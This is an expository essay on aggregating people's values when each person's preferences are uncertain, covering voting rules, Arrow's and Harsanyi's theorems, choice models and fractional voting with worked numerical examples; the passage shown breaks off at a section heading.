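# Aggregating people's values when each person's values are themselves uncertain

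## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can reach a decision based on its members' preferences among options such as candidates, laws, budgets or restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the subject to the eighteenth-century thinkers Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and its modern growth to Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. In most of the classical theory, each person provides one definite ranking of the options, or one definite set of numerical scores for them, and the theorist asks how to combine these.

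We often don't have a definite ranking for each person. A person may be unsure what matters, may choose differently from one day to the next, or may know their own values when the survey measuring them is crude. In each case, the input should be a probability distribution over possible rankings. How to combine these distributions is a newer question than how to combine definite rankings, and stating it precisely requires some of the older theory.

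### Voting with definite rankings

Theorists call the full list of inputs, one per person, a profile. A ranking orders the options without showing how far apart they are. A utility function also shows the distances, because it gives each option a number, its utility, for how good that option is by the person's own values. Judging whether one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's requires an interpersonal comparison, which the utility functions alone don't provide.

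The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with 21 voters who rank four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Under plurality rule, the option with the most first places wins. That is A, with eight, even though the other 13 voters all rank A last. The Borda rule gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, so B wins with 44 points, against 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D. C beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote: A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10, and D by 14 to 7. An option that beats every rival this way is called a Condorcet winner. The Copeland rule elects the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, which is also C.

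Borda and Copeland disagree here because the Borda score includes the margin of each pairwise contest, while the Copeland score includes only who won. B loses to C by one vote but beats D by 21 to 0, and only the Borda score reflects the size of those results. Once votes can be fractional, these two kinds of rule will respond very differently to a person who is nearly undecided.

A Condorcet winner need not exist. If three voters have the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, calls this paradox the root cause of the central impossibility theorems in the field, of which Arrow's is the best known.

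Arrow asked which procedures could turn any profile of rankings into a collective ranking while meeting some modest-looking conditions. In the form the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them, they are:

- The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
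- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always carry over to the collective ranking.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how people order those two. (This one goes by the name of independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

Arrow proved that with more than two options no procedure meets all five. Pairwise majority voting fails on the second, as the circle above shows. The Borda rule fails on the last, as an example from Brandt shows. Three voters rank A-B-C and two rank B-C-A, so B wins with seven points to A's six. If the two voters change their ballots to B-A-C, A wins with eight points to B's seven, even though no voter has changed their ranking of A against B.

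Arrow deliberately admitted only rankings as inputs. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he saw no use for information about the strength of preferences, even if someone could collect it. Sen later widened the framework to include utilities and various assumptions about how far they can be compared between people. A theorist who accepts full comparability can add up everyone's utilities and avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Much of the disagreement about uncertain inputs repeats this older one, since some proposals need comparable utilities and others are attempts to do without them.

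### From a ranking to a distribution

Arrow's framework already includes one kind of uncertainty. He wanted a procedure that could handle every profile because someone has to choose the procedure before learning what people prefer. That uncertainty ends when the ballots come in. But in an uncertain profile, each person's entry is a probability distribution over rankings or utility functions, and it remains a distribution even after everyone has answered as fully as they can.

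*A general concept of majority rule* (Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman, 2002) observes that until recently much of social choice theory had assumed fixed preferences, and most of it had also assumed that preferences form neat rankings. The paper generalizes majority rule to accept probability distributions over preferences of almost any form, including random utilities. Ordinary voting is a special case. A person with a definite ranking assigns it probability 1, and the tally of an ordinary election is a distribution whose probabilities are shares of the electorate.

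A single undecided person can therefore look exactly like a divided crowd. Someone who gives one-third credence (degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1) to each of the three rankings in the cycle above prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability two-thirds. Each ranking is coherent, but together they produce a Condorcet cycle within one person. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, the economist Si (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a population, in which three equal groups, each certain of a different ranking, produce the same three numbers.

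Computer scientists have worked with uncertain profiles for some time, mostly asking what can be computed from them. *Social Welfare Maximization in Approval-Based Committee Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) is one example, and it cites earlier research by Hazon and colleagues on the probability that a given candidate wins under plurality, Borda and other rules. That probability is useful for forecasting, but whether the group ought to choose the most likely winner is a separate question, and the answer may depend on where the probabilities came from.

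### Three places a probability can come from

Suppose all anyone has written down about a person is that they prefer A to B with probability 0.55.

A person may be unsure what they value. For example, a councillor voting on whether to drain a wetland may have a credence of 0.55 that it matters for its own sake, and 0.45 that it matters only for the people who use it. This is moral uncertainty, which differs from uncertainty about facts, such as whether the drained land would flood. Ordinary decision theory handles the risk of flooding by weighting the councillor's utility for each outcome by its probability. It offers less help when the councillor is unsure of the utilities themselves. Some philosophers describe this doubt as credence divided among rival moral theories. In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021)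 gives the example of a voter who thinks a candidate will be a good president with probability one-half. The voter could be unsure about the candidate or about what makes a president good.

The person's choices may instead vary from one occasion to the next. Strzalecki, in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, reports that when experimenters repeat a choice, a substantial fraction of people's answers reverse, whether the trials are days or minutes apart. The 0.55 is then a frequency, and the person may feel no doubt on any one occasion. Economists disagree about what causes this variation. *Deliberately Stochastic* sorts most of the models into two classes: those in which preferences themselves shift at random, and those in which people have stable preferences but sometimes fail to act on them. The difference is large for collective choice, because a choice reflects what the person prefers at the time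 if their preferences have shifted, but not if they have made a mistake.

The remaining possibility is that the person has a settled preference but the observer is uncertain what it is. A short questionnaire, a few comparisons or a noisy rating scale might leave the observer only 0.55 confident that this person prefers A. Pooling data from many people makes this worse. Si points out that if 60% of choices in a dataset favour A over B, every person may choose A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people may always choose A and the rest never do.

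These cases overlap. To an observer, a person with stable preferences who makes mistakes looks much like a person with settled values that have been measured inaccurately. A person whose choices vary may also know that they vary. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) models people who still misperceive what an option is worth to them at the moment of choosing, and it treats the probabilities people state in surveys as their own advance probabilities of choosing each option. Such a person has a credence about their own future behaviour, which is somewhere between uncertainty about their values and mere variability in their choices.

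One formula can cover all these cases because probability theory requires only that the numbers be non-negative and add up to 1, whether they represent beliefs, frequencies or error rates. The cases differ in what happens when the question is repeated. Suppose the observer's instrument gives the right answer 55% of the time, with independent errors, and the observer starts from even odds. One reading in favour of A leaves the observer 0.55 confident of A. The majority of 101 readings is right with probability about 0.84, and the majority of 1,001 with probability above 0.999, so more readings can remove most of the observer's uncertainty. If a person's preferences really do fluctuate, a thousand further trials only establish more firmly that the figure is 0.55. Asking the torn councillor a thousand times produces a thousand reports of the same doubt, though time, argument or experience might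 change the number.

The sensible response can therefore depend on where the uncertainty comes from. For the badly measured person, the remedy is a better measurement, and the 0.45 on B may correspond to nothing in that person. The councillor has real doubts in both directions, so there may be a case for delaying or for choosing something tolerable either way. If tastes fluctuate and the decision recurs, the group might let the outcome follow people's tastes at the time. But a group that must act once, now, with no chance to learn more, faces the same 0.55 whichever explanation is true, and someone could reasonably hold that the number's origin then stops mattering. Theories of uncertain aggregation disagree about whether that is right.

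### What each simplification throws away

A distribution over utility functions is the richest input in common use, and few people could supply one. Most methods work with something thinner.

Replacing utilities with rankings is the first step that loses information. Suppose two people each prefer X to Y with probability 0.7. For the first person, the better option is better by 1 unit, whichever it is. For the second, if X is better, it is better by 1 unit, but if Y is better, it is better by 20. Both people have the same distribution over rankings, with 0.7 on X above Y and 0.3 on Y above X. The second person's large stake in the less likely possibility can't be recovered from those rankings.

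The second cut reduces rankings to pairwise probabilities, the probability for each pair of options that the person prefers one to the other. This loses no information with two options, but it can with three. Suppose one person is torn evenly between the rankings A-B-C and C-B-A, and another between B-A-C and C-A-B. Every pairwise probability is one-half for both people, yet the first person ranks A first with probability one-half and the second never does. The Borda and Copeland rules need only pairwise information, so they treat these two people the same, while plurality rule distinguishes them because it uses first-place probabilities.

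Regenwetter and colleagues define the net preference probability of a ranking as its probability minus the probability of the reverse ranking, and they show that majority comparisons depend only on these net probabilities. If a person is equally likely to hold the rankings A-B-C and C-B-A, the two cancel, and the person counts the same as someone who is completely indifferent. Whether a person torn between opposite convictions should count the same as a person who does not care is a moral question, and anyone who collects only pairwise probabilities implicitly assumes that they should.

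These losses are accepted because the alternative is so much larger. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings but only 45 pairs. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* discusses ballots on which an unsure voter would report a probability for every set of candidates they might approve of. It rejects them as too complex, since a voter would have to supply 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 numbers for *m* candidates, or 1,023 for ten. It offers a simpler ballot with one approval probability per candidate, but this ballot can't record links between candidates, such as a voter's knowing that they will end up approving of either A or B but not both.

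Using separate distributions for Person 1 and Person 2 also loses information about whether their uncertainties are correlated. For example, two friends whose views depend on the same argument may both end up favoring A or both end up favoring B. This information is needed for rules that evaluate whole scenarios, but not for those that add up values one person at a time.

### The Plackett-Luce model

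Getting from utilities to probabilities requires a model of how a person's answers vary. A common choice is the Plackett-Luce model, which *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) uses to work out how much total utility a voting rule can lose when votes are noisy. In this model, each option has a fixed utility *u* for the person, who perceives that utility plus a random error and ranks the options by perceived utility. The errors are independent across options and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with spread 1/β. A high β therefore means little noise and rankings that closely follow the utilities.

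The same model has a second description that is easier to calculate with. Give each option a strength of e<sup>βu</sup>. The person picks a first choice with probability proportional to strength, then a second choice from what is left in the same way, and so on down. With only two options this becomes

Pr(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u<sub>X</sub> − u<sub>Y</sub>))).

The two-option form is also called the Bradley-Terry model. Alipour and Goyal note that it is the usual way to model human comparisons when training AI language models on people's feedback.

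Let β be 2 and let X, Y and Z have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. The gap between X and Y is 0.5, so the person puts X above Y with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−1</sup>), or about 0.73. The strengths are roughly 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which makes X the first choice with probability 0.67. The ranking that matches the utilities, X-Y-Z, has a probability of about 0.49.

Inverting the formula turns a probability into a utility gap multiplied by β. For a person who prefers A with probability 0.55, β(u<sub>A</sub> − u<sub>B</sub>) = ln(0.55/0.45), which is about 0.2. Doubling every gap and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so we cannot tell from the data whether a person has strong preferences and noisy choices or mild preferences and more consistent choices. Comparing gaps between people on this basis means assuming that they are equally noisy, and giving them the same β is itself an interpersonal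 comparison.

The model also implies that near-even choices mean nearly equal utilities, which Si doubts. A choice between two health insurance plans may be close to even because the plans are hard to compare, even though one is much better for the person choosing. Si gives the example of someone who picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability only 0.6. Under Plackett-Luce the odds multiply, so odds of nine to one for each of the first two choices imply odds of 81 to one for A over C, a probability of about 0.99. If a real person chose in Si's pattern, the 0.6 would reflect the difficulty of comparing A and C, and someone using the formula would mistake it for a small difference in value.

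### A worked example: three people, two options

A small case will serve to compare the different ways of combining uncertain inputs. Three people must choose between A and B.

| Person | Probability | Prefers | Gain from getting the preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | A | 10 |
| 1 | 0.45 | B | 1 |
| 2 | 0.55 | A | 10 |
| 2 | 0.45 | B | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | B | 2 |

Persons 1 and 2 are each unsure whether they prefer A or B, and their doubts are independent. Each leans slightly towards A. For each of them, A is better than B by 10 units if they prefer A, and B is better than A by only 1 unit if they prefer B. Person 3 is certain of preferring B, and gains 2 units from it. The units are the same for all three people, so the table assumes interpersonal comparisons that Arrow would have refused to make. Readers who also reject such comparisons can ignore the last column and use the other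 three.

The probabilities can be read in any of the ways above. Persons 1 and 2 may be torn, changeable, or merely badly measured. But the probabilities do not fit the Plackett-Luce model, which assumes one fixed utility gap with noise around it. In that model, a probability of 0.55 would mean a slight, steady preference for A. Here the gap itself is uncertain, and is either large in A's favour or small in B's.

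## Adding up each person's expected utility

The most direct way to choose between A and B is to use every number in the table. We multiply each gain by its probability to get each option's expected utility for each person, add up the results, and choose the option with the higher total. If we count a person's less preferred option as zero, Persons 1 and 2 each have an expected utility of 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 for A and 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 for B, so each favours A by 5.05. Person 3 favours B by 2. A's total is therefore higher by 5.05 + 5.05 − 2 = 8.1.

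Much of the rule's appeal is that ignoring the size of people's gains can lead to very bad choices. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, imagines five kindergarten children, four of whom prefer option x to option y. On that information, x looks like the obvious choice. Pearce then supposes we learn that the four children get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that will be treated only under y. No child's ranking has changed, but Pearce switches to y at once, and almost anyone would do the same. If rankings matter mainly as evidence of what each option would be like for each person, it makes sense to use better evidence when we have it.

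That is a reason to consider the size of gains, but it doesn't by itself justify multiplying them by probabilities and adding them up, because there are many other ways to combine the same numbers.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism while taking the adding-up for granted. The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived it from assumptions that don't mention totals at all. They concern lotteries over outcomes, with probabilities that everyone accepts:

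- Each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The person can compare any two lotteries, and does so without cycles. Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both doesn't change which one they prefer. No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.
- The group's preferences obey the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first. (This is the Pareto principle.)

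John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already proved that anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Harsanyi showed that with the Pareto principle added, the group's utility function *W* must be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

*W* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>n</sub>*U*<sub>n</sub> + *b*, with every weight *a*<sub>i</sub> positive.

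Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both of them like coconuts least. Under one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. Under another, it decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Ann has a half chance of an apple either way, and Bob a half chance of a strawberry. Neither has a reason to care which lottery the group picks, so by the Pareto principle the group must be indifferent too. Set the value of two coconuts at zero, and this indifference means

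½ *W*(apple, strawberry) = ½ *W*(apple, coconut) + ½ *W*(coconut, strawberry).

The value of satisfying both people is the value of satisfying Ann alone plus the value of satisfying Bob alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, the group has to follow Ann's preferences, so Ann's part of the sum is her utility times some constant. The same goes for Bob.

*Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni 2023) gives a geometric proof that shows the role of unanimity more clearly. With finitely many outcomes, each utility function is a list of numbers, or a vector. If the group's vector isn't a weighted sum of the individual vectors and a constant vector, then it has a component at right angles to all of them. Shifting the probabilities slightly in the direction of that component changes the group's expected utility but no individual's. The group would then prefer one set of probabilities to another while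 every member is indifferent between them, which the Pareto principle forbids.

In Harsanyi's setting, people know what they value but are unsure what will happen. To apply his theorem to an uncertain profile, we have to assume that doubt about values works like any other doubt, so that "the group picks A and Person 1 turns out to prefer B" is an outcome with a probability and a utility. Philosophers who take this step for moral theories call it maximising expected choiceworthiness. Hänni lists a person torn between moral theories as a possible application of the theorem, but warns that a theory such as deontology, which judges acts by duties and prohibitions, may not correspond to a rational ranking of outcomes.

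The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Doubling Person 3's utility scale and halving Person 3's weight leaves the sum unchanged, so the axioms alone can't establish that the three people count equally. In the example, B would win if Person 3's weight were more than 5.05 times that of each of the others. Another of Harsanyi's arguments does give equal weights. An impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of the group, with that member's preferences, should choose whatever has the highest average utility. In the example, the observer would expect to gain 8.1/3 = 2.7 from A. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, object that once observers have given up their own preferences, it is unclear who is judging. They add that observers with different attitudes to risk would reach different results.

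Amartya Sen's more basic objection was that the utilities in the theorem may not measure well-being, because they come from choices between lotteries. Someone who takes a sure $500 over an even chance of $1,000 may get less out of the second $500 than the first, or may dislike risk, and the same utility function fits either explanation. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen recognised the theorem as a mathematical achievement but considered it "primarily a representation theorem", a result about how preferences can be written as a formula, rather than a defence of utilitarianism. Mongin and Pivato take a milder view. They agree that the theorem's axioms don't make the utilities a measure of well-being, but point out that further axioms could, and that doubting whether the utilities measure well-being is different from showing that they don't. That is logically correct, but utilitarians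 still have to defend an extra assumption.

### Averaging and adding in either order

There are two ways to calculate the total. We can average over each person's possible values and then add up the people, as above. Or we can list every combination of values the group might have, add up the utilities in each, and then average over the combinations. In the example there are three cases:

| Persons 1 and 2 | Probability | A's lead over B |
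|---|---|---|
| Both prefer A | 0.3025 | 10 + 10 − 2 = 18 |
| One prefers A, the other B | 0.495 | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 |
| Both prefer B | 0.2025 | −1 − 1 − 2 = −4 |

The average is again 5.445 + 3.465 − 0.81 = 8.1, because with fixed weights the expected value of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the expected values.

This holds even if people's doubts are linked. Suppose Persons 1 and 2 depend on the same argument and will certainly end up agreeing. Then A leads by 18 with probability 0.55 and trails by 4 with probability 0.45, and the average is still 8.1. An organiser therefore needs only one expected utility per person per option, and can ignore how one person's uncertainty relates to another's. But the chance that B is really the better choice rises from about 20% to 45%, and this doesn't affect the rule's result. Anyone who wants the group to be cautious about such risks needs a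 different rule.

The convenience also disappears if the weights depend on what people turn out to value. The same happens if the rule rescales each person's utilities, because rescaling before averaging can give a different answer from rescaling after.

### Unknown weights and noisy reports

In practice nobody knows the right weights, and people report their utilities inaccurately. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, shows that in a large population this may matter surprisingly little. Suppose the true average utility of an option *a* is

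*U*(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σ *c*<sub>i</sub>*u*<sub>i</sub>(*a*),

where *u*<sub>i</sub> is person *i*'s utility on their own scale and the constant *c*<sub>i</sub> converts it to a common one. The planner doesn't know any of the constants, and sees only a noisy report *v*<sub>i</sub> = *u*<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>. So the planner leaves out the constants, averages the reports, and picks the option with the highest average. Pivato makes three assumptions:

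- The constants are independent across people, with mean 1 and variance at most σ<sub>c</sub>².
- The errors are independent across people and of the constants, with mean 0 and variance at most σ<sub>ε</sub>².
- For every option, the average of people's squared utilities is below *M*².

The theorem then states that with at least

8(*M*²σ<sub>c</sub>² + σ<sub>ε</sub>²) / (*p*δ²)

people, the chosen option's true average utility falls more than δ short of the best possible with probability less than *p*. The reason is that the planner's average misses the true one by an amount with mean zero and a variance of at most (*M*²σ<sub>c</sub>² + σ<sub>ε</sub>²)/*n*, which shrinks as the population grows. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can land far from its mean, does the rest.

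In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, with *M* = 5, σ<sub>c</sub>² = 1 and σ<sub>ε</sub>² = 5. The planner wants a 99% probability, so *p* = 0.01, of being within 0.2 of the optimum (δ = 0.2, about 1.1% of the range). The formula gives 8 × 30 / 0.0004 = 600,000 people. That is the population of a big city, but the tolerance is strict, and doubling δ to 0.4 cuts the number to 150,000.

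The formula's guarantee, including the figure of 600,000 people in the example, holds only for two options. The proof applies the error bound to the truly best option and to the apparent winner, but the apparent winner may have won because its errors happened to be favourable. It is safer to bound the error for every option at once, which for *k* options multiplies the required population by *k*/2. With ten options, the example would need three million people for the same guarantee, though smaller numbers will often do because Chebyshev's inequality is very conservative.

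Independence matters more than any of this. An error that everyone shares doesn't average out, however many people answer.

### If comparisons between people are impossible

Arrow would have rejected this calculation because it needs the constants *c*<sub>i</sub>. If comparing one person's gain with another's makes no sense, the planner has nothing to estimate. Pivato replies that such comparisons can be meaningful in principle even if nobody can make them precisely. We can think there is a fact about whether a stranger feels things more strongly than we do, even if we have no idea what it is. If there are such facts, the theorem shows that the planner for a large group doesn't need to know each one.

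This answers the objection that comparisons are too hard to make, but not the objection that there is nothing to compare. It also assumes that the constants exist and that the planner knows their mean. Pivato says that setting the mean at 1 loses no generality, since we can always move a different mean into the utility function, but the planner can do this only if they know the mean. If the people who favour B tend to care more than the people who favour A, and the planner doesn't know this, the estimate will be wrong in the same direction however large the population is.

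Pearce credits another reply to the sceptic to Hildreth, an early critic of Arrow. Whenever people disagree, any procedure without a dictator has to let some people's preferences outweigh others', and giving everyone one vote does this too. This doesn't prove that comparisons between people's utilities are meaningful, but it makes it awkward to reject adding utilities for relying on such comparisons and then accept majority rule.

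### When ordinary ballots come close

Relative utilitarianism chooses the scales by setting each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, and then adds the utilities. If people know their own utilities and report them honestly, Pivato's formula simplifies to 8σ<sub>c</sub>²/(*p*δ²), because *M* is 1 and there are no errors. The rule also limits how much people can exaggerate, though they can still vote strategically by giving every option either 0 or 1.

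With only two options, relative utilitarianism is majority rule. It would give the four kindergarten children their extra toy, and the result would be the same with a million copies of the kindergarten. The theorem doesn't apply to this case because the strength of a child's preference depends on which option the child prefers.

When ballots contain only rankings, an observer can still guess at the utilities behind them. Pearce models an observer who does this rationally, respects unanimous preferences and treats everyone alike. By Arrow's theorem, such an observer must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, if someone ranks five other options between A and B, the observer can treat this as some evidence that A and B are far apart in utility for that person. Pearce therefore interprets Arrow's theorem as a reason not to discard information.

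The Borda rule treats the steps in utility between neighbouring options as equal. Pivato examines this assumption by drawing random utilities for each person and assigning them to options in the order of the person's ranking. With three options and any symmetric distribution, the middle option is on average halfway between the other two, so the Borda rule approaches the utilitarian choice as the population grows. With more options, the best scores depend on the distribution. For seven options and a normal distribution, on a scale from −1 to 1, second place should score about 0.56 and third place 0.26, while the Borda rule gives them 0.67 and 0.33. Approval voting, in which voters mark every option they find good enough, suits cases where people sort options into good and bad and care less about differences within each group.

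A Condorcet winner exists and maximises total utility if, for every pair of options, the median and mean gains from choosing one over the other have the same sign. This is because a majority prefers A to B when the median person gains from A, and A has the higher total utility when the mean gain is positive. Pivato proves that this condition is very likely to hold in large populations under some standard models, for instance if utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution with a different mean for each option. It fails in the kindergarten example, where the median child gains a toy from x but one child's death makes the mean gain negative. Pivato leaves open the empirical question of which kind of case is more common in real decisions.

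### Giving priority to people who do badly

Adding up utilities treats a gain of one unit as equally important whoever gets it. Many people think it matters more when it goes to someone who has little. A simple way to express this is to add up the square roots of people's utilities, which gives more weight to gains at the bottom. But then the result can depend on whether we average over the uncertainty about each person's values before or after taking the square roots.

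Suppose a person's values are uncertain, so that X is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to them, while Y is certain to be worth 0.4. If we average before taking the square root, X scores about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) and beats Y, which scores about 0.63. If we take the square root first, X still has equal chances of 1 and 0, so it averages 0.5 and loses to Y's 0.63.

Welfare economists call averaging within each person first the *ex ante* approach, and evaluating each possible result first the *ex post* approach. An example from Mongin and Pivato shows that the ex post approach can choose a plan that every member of the group likes less than the alternative. Under the first plan, a coin toss decides which of two people gets 9 and which gets 81. Under the second, it decides who gets 25 and who gets 64. Each person expects 45 from the first plan and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer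 the first. But if the ex post approach scores each result by adding the square roots of the two amounts, which favors more equal results, the first plan scores 3 + 9 = 12 and the second scores 5 + 8 = 13 however the coin lands, so it chooses the second.

Plain addition avoids this conflict only by ignoring equality, which the economist Peter Diamond thought was a mistake. If only one of two people can have a benefit, the expected sum is the same whether we toss a coin for it or just give it to one of them, but the coin toss seems fairer. Harsanyi later replied that the "great lottery of life" had already given both people their chance by deciding who they would be.

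When values are uncertain, whether to average or take the root first may depend on where the uncertainty comes from. If the 50% reflects a poor survey, the person will end up with 1 or 0, never 0.5, which is a reason to take the root first. If the person is permanently torn, 0.5 may be a fair description of what X is worth to them. In the case of A and B, A wins either way, by about 1.93 if we average first and 1.16 if we take roots first.

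### When people disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses the example of two gentlemen planning a duel to show what can happen when they don't. Each gives utility 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to losing, and each is 85% sure that he will win. The duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each of them, so both want to fight, and the sum of their expected utilities is also higher if they do. But one man will win and the other will die, so their actual utilities will add up to 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins. The two men agree to fight only because their opposite beliefs about who will win cancel out their opposite preferences about who should. Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*.

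Mongin also proved that the problem is general. Mongin and Pivato state the result for two people who have different utility functions but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects. If each person and the group maximise expected utility using their own probabilities, the group can obey the Pareto principle only if the two people have identical beliefs. The group must multiply one set of probabilities by one utility function. This generally cannot reproduce the sum of the two people's expected utilities, which multiplies each person's utility function by that person's own probabilities.

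Gilboa and colleagues weaken the Pareto principle so that the group has to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its beliefs a weighted average of individual beliefs. With equal weights, the group in the duel example believes each man has an even chance of winning, and it prefers to call the duel off.

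*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) gives an example in which even the weaker principle goes wrong. Ann and Bob both start with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 for three possible states of the world, r, s and t. One act pays both of them 100 in r or t, and another pays both of them 100 in s. Ann then privately learns that t is false, and Bob privately learns that r is false. Each is now about 96% confident that the first act will pay, and since they agree on this probability, under the weaker principle the group should choose it. But their combined information implies that the true state is s, so the first act pays nothing. Averaging their beliefs doesn't fix this, because the average also gives the first act about a 96% chance of paying.

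So an organiser who asks people only for an overall expected utility will take on their factual mistakes along with their values. It is safer to ask about facts and values separately, and to settle the factual probabilities by pooling evidence. In the wetland case, the council could ask a hydrologist about flooding and let the councillors judge how much flooding matters.

Doubts about one's own values don't raise this problem in the same way. Person 1's 0.55 is about Person 1's values and Person 2's number is about Person 2's values, so the two can differ without contradicting each other. But if there is a fact about whether wetlands matter for their own sake, two councillors with different credences that they do disagree about that fact, and their agreement on a policy could be as spurious as the duellists'.

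### People who have no probabilities

Some people can say what they might value but not how likely each possibility is. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) gives each person a set of utility functions instead of a single one. The person ranks one lottery at least as high as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If the functions disagree about which lottery is better, the person has no ranking of the two. The set can represent real indecision, or an observer's incomplete knowledge of someone who has made up their mind.

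Under a Pareto condition and some technical assumptions, the group also has a set of utility functions, each a weighted sum that takes one function from each person's set. This keeps the utilitarian form, but the theorem doesn't determine which sums belong in the group's set. The group may have a complete ranking even if none of its members do, or an incomplete one even if they all have complete rankings. If we remove the probabilities from the example and count everyone equally, A scores 18 more than B in one possible sum, 7 more in others, and 4 less in another, so a group that requires all the sums to agree can't rank A and B.

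Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, also requires a single procedure that works for every profile of such sets and satisfies a version of Arrow's independence condition. No such procedure can always give a complete ranking that obeys the independence axiom of expected utility theory, unless it ranks everything equal. Danan considers giving up completeness, which again requires all the sums to agree, or giving up the independence axiom and judging each option by its lowest sum. With equal weights, and each person's less preferred option again at zero, A's lowest sum is 0 and B's is 2, because Person 3 is sure to gain from B, so B ranks higher. A's lead of 8.1 depends on having, and trusting, probabilities for what Persons 1 and 2 value.

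## Counting probabilities as fractions of a vote

Adding up expected utilities requires measuring each person's gain on a shared scale. A simpler proposal uses only the probabilities. A person who prefers A with probability 0.55 gives 0.55 of a vote to A and 0.45 to B. In the example, Persons 1 and 2 together give A 1.1 votes and B 0.9. Person 3 gives B a whole vote, so B wins by 1.9 to 1.1, even though A's total expected utility was higher by 8.1 units. The results differ because Persons 1 and 2 are only slightly more likely to prefer A, and the fractional count leaves out how much A would be worth to them if they do prefer it.

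### A majority rule for distributions

The fractional count is an application of the general majority rule that Regenwetter and colleagues proposed. Their rule adds up the net preference probability (a ranking's probability minus its reverse's) of every ranking that puts A above B, which gives

NP<sub>AB</sub> = Pr(A is better than B) − Pr(B is better than A),

and A has a majority over B when this is positive. To apply the rule to a group of uncertain people, we pool their distributions with equal weight. In the example, the pooled probability is 1.1/3, or about 0.37, for A and 0.63 for B.

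Because the rule compares options two at a time, people's preferences don't have to form rankings. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A adds a vote to the first option in each pair. Suppose two people have this cycle, two have the reverse cycle, and a fifth ranks A-B-C. The first four cancel out, so the group ends up with the fifth person's ranking even though most of its members have incoherent preferences. Someone torn evenly between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B prefers A to B with probability two-thirds and so contributes a net one-third of a vote to A over B, whereas someone certain of the cycle contributes a full vote.

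Preferences can also be incomplete. Someone who can't compare A with B adds nothing to either side, and neither does someone who finds them equally good. The result therefore depends on what we count as a preference. Suppose two people rate A higher by 1 point and a third rates B higher by 5. If any difference counts, A wins by two votes to one. If only differences of at least 2 points count, B wins by one vote to none. Regenwetter and colleagues report that with real approval ballots and survey ratings, the majority an analyst infers can depend critically on such assumptions.

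Their definition allows the probabilities to come from any source, including random error. But they argue that social choice theory should aggregate preferences that really vary, and that treating the variation as noise around a true value is neither useful nor realistic for this purpose. This approach suits people who are torn or whose preferences change. But if Person 1 has a settled preference and the survey was poor, then 0.55 is only the observer's best estimate of a vote that is really 0 or 1.

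### A reason to add the fractions

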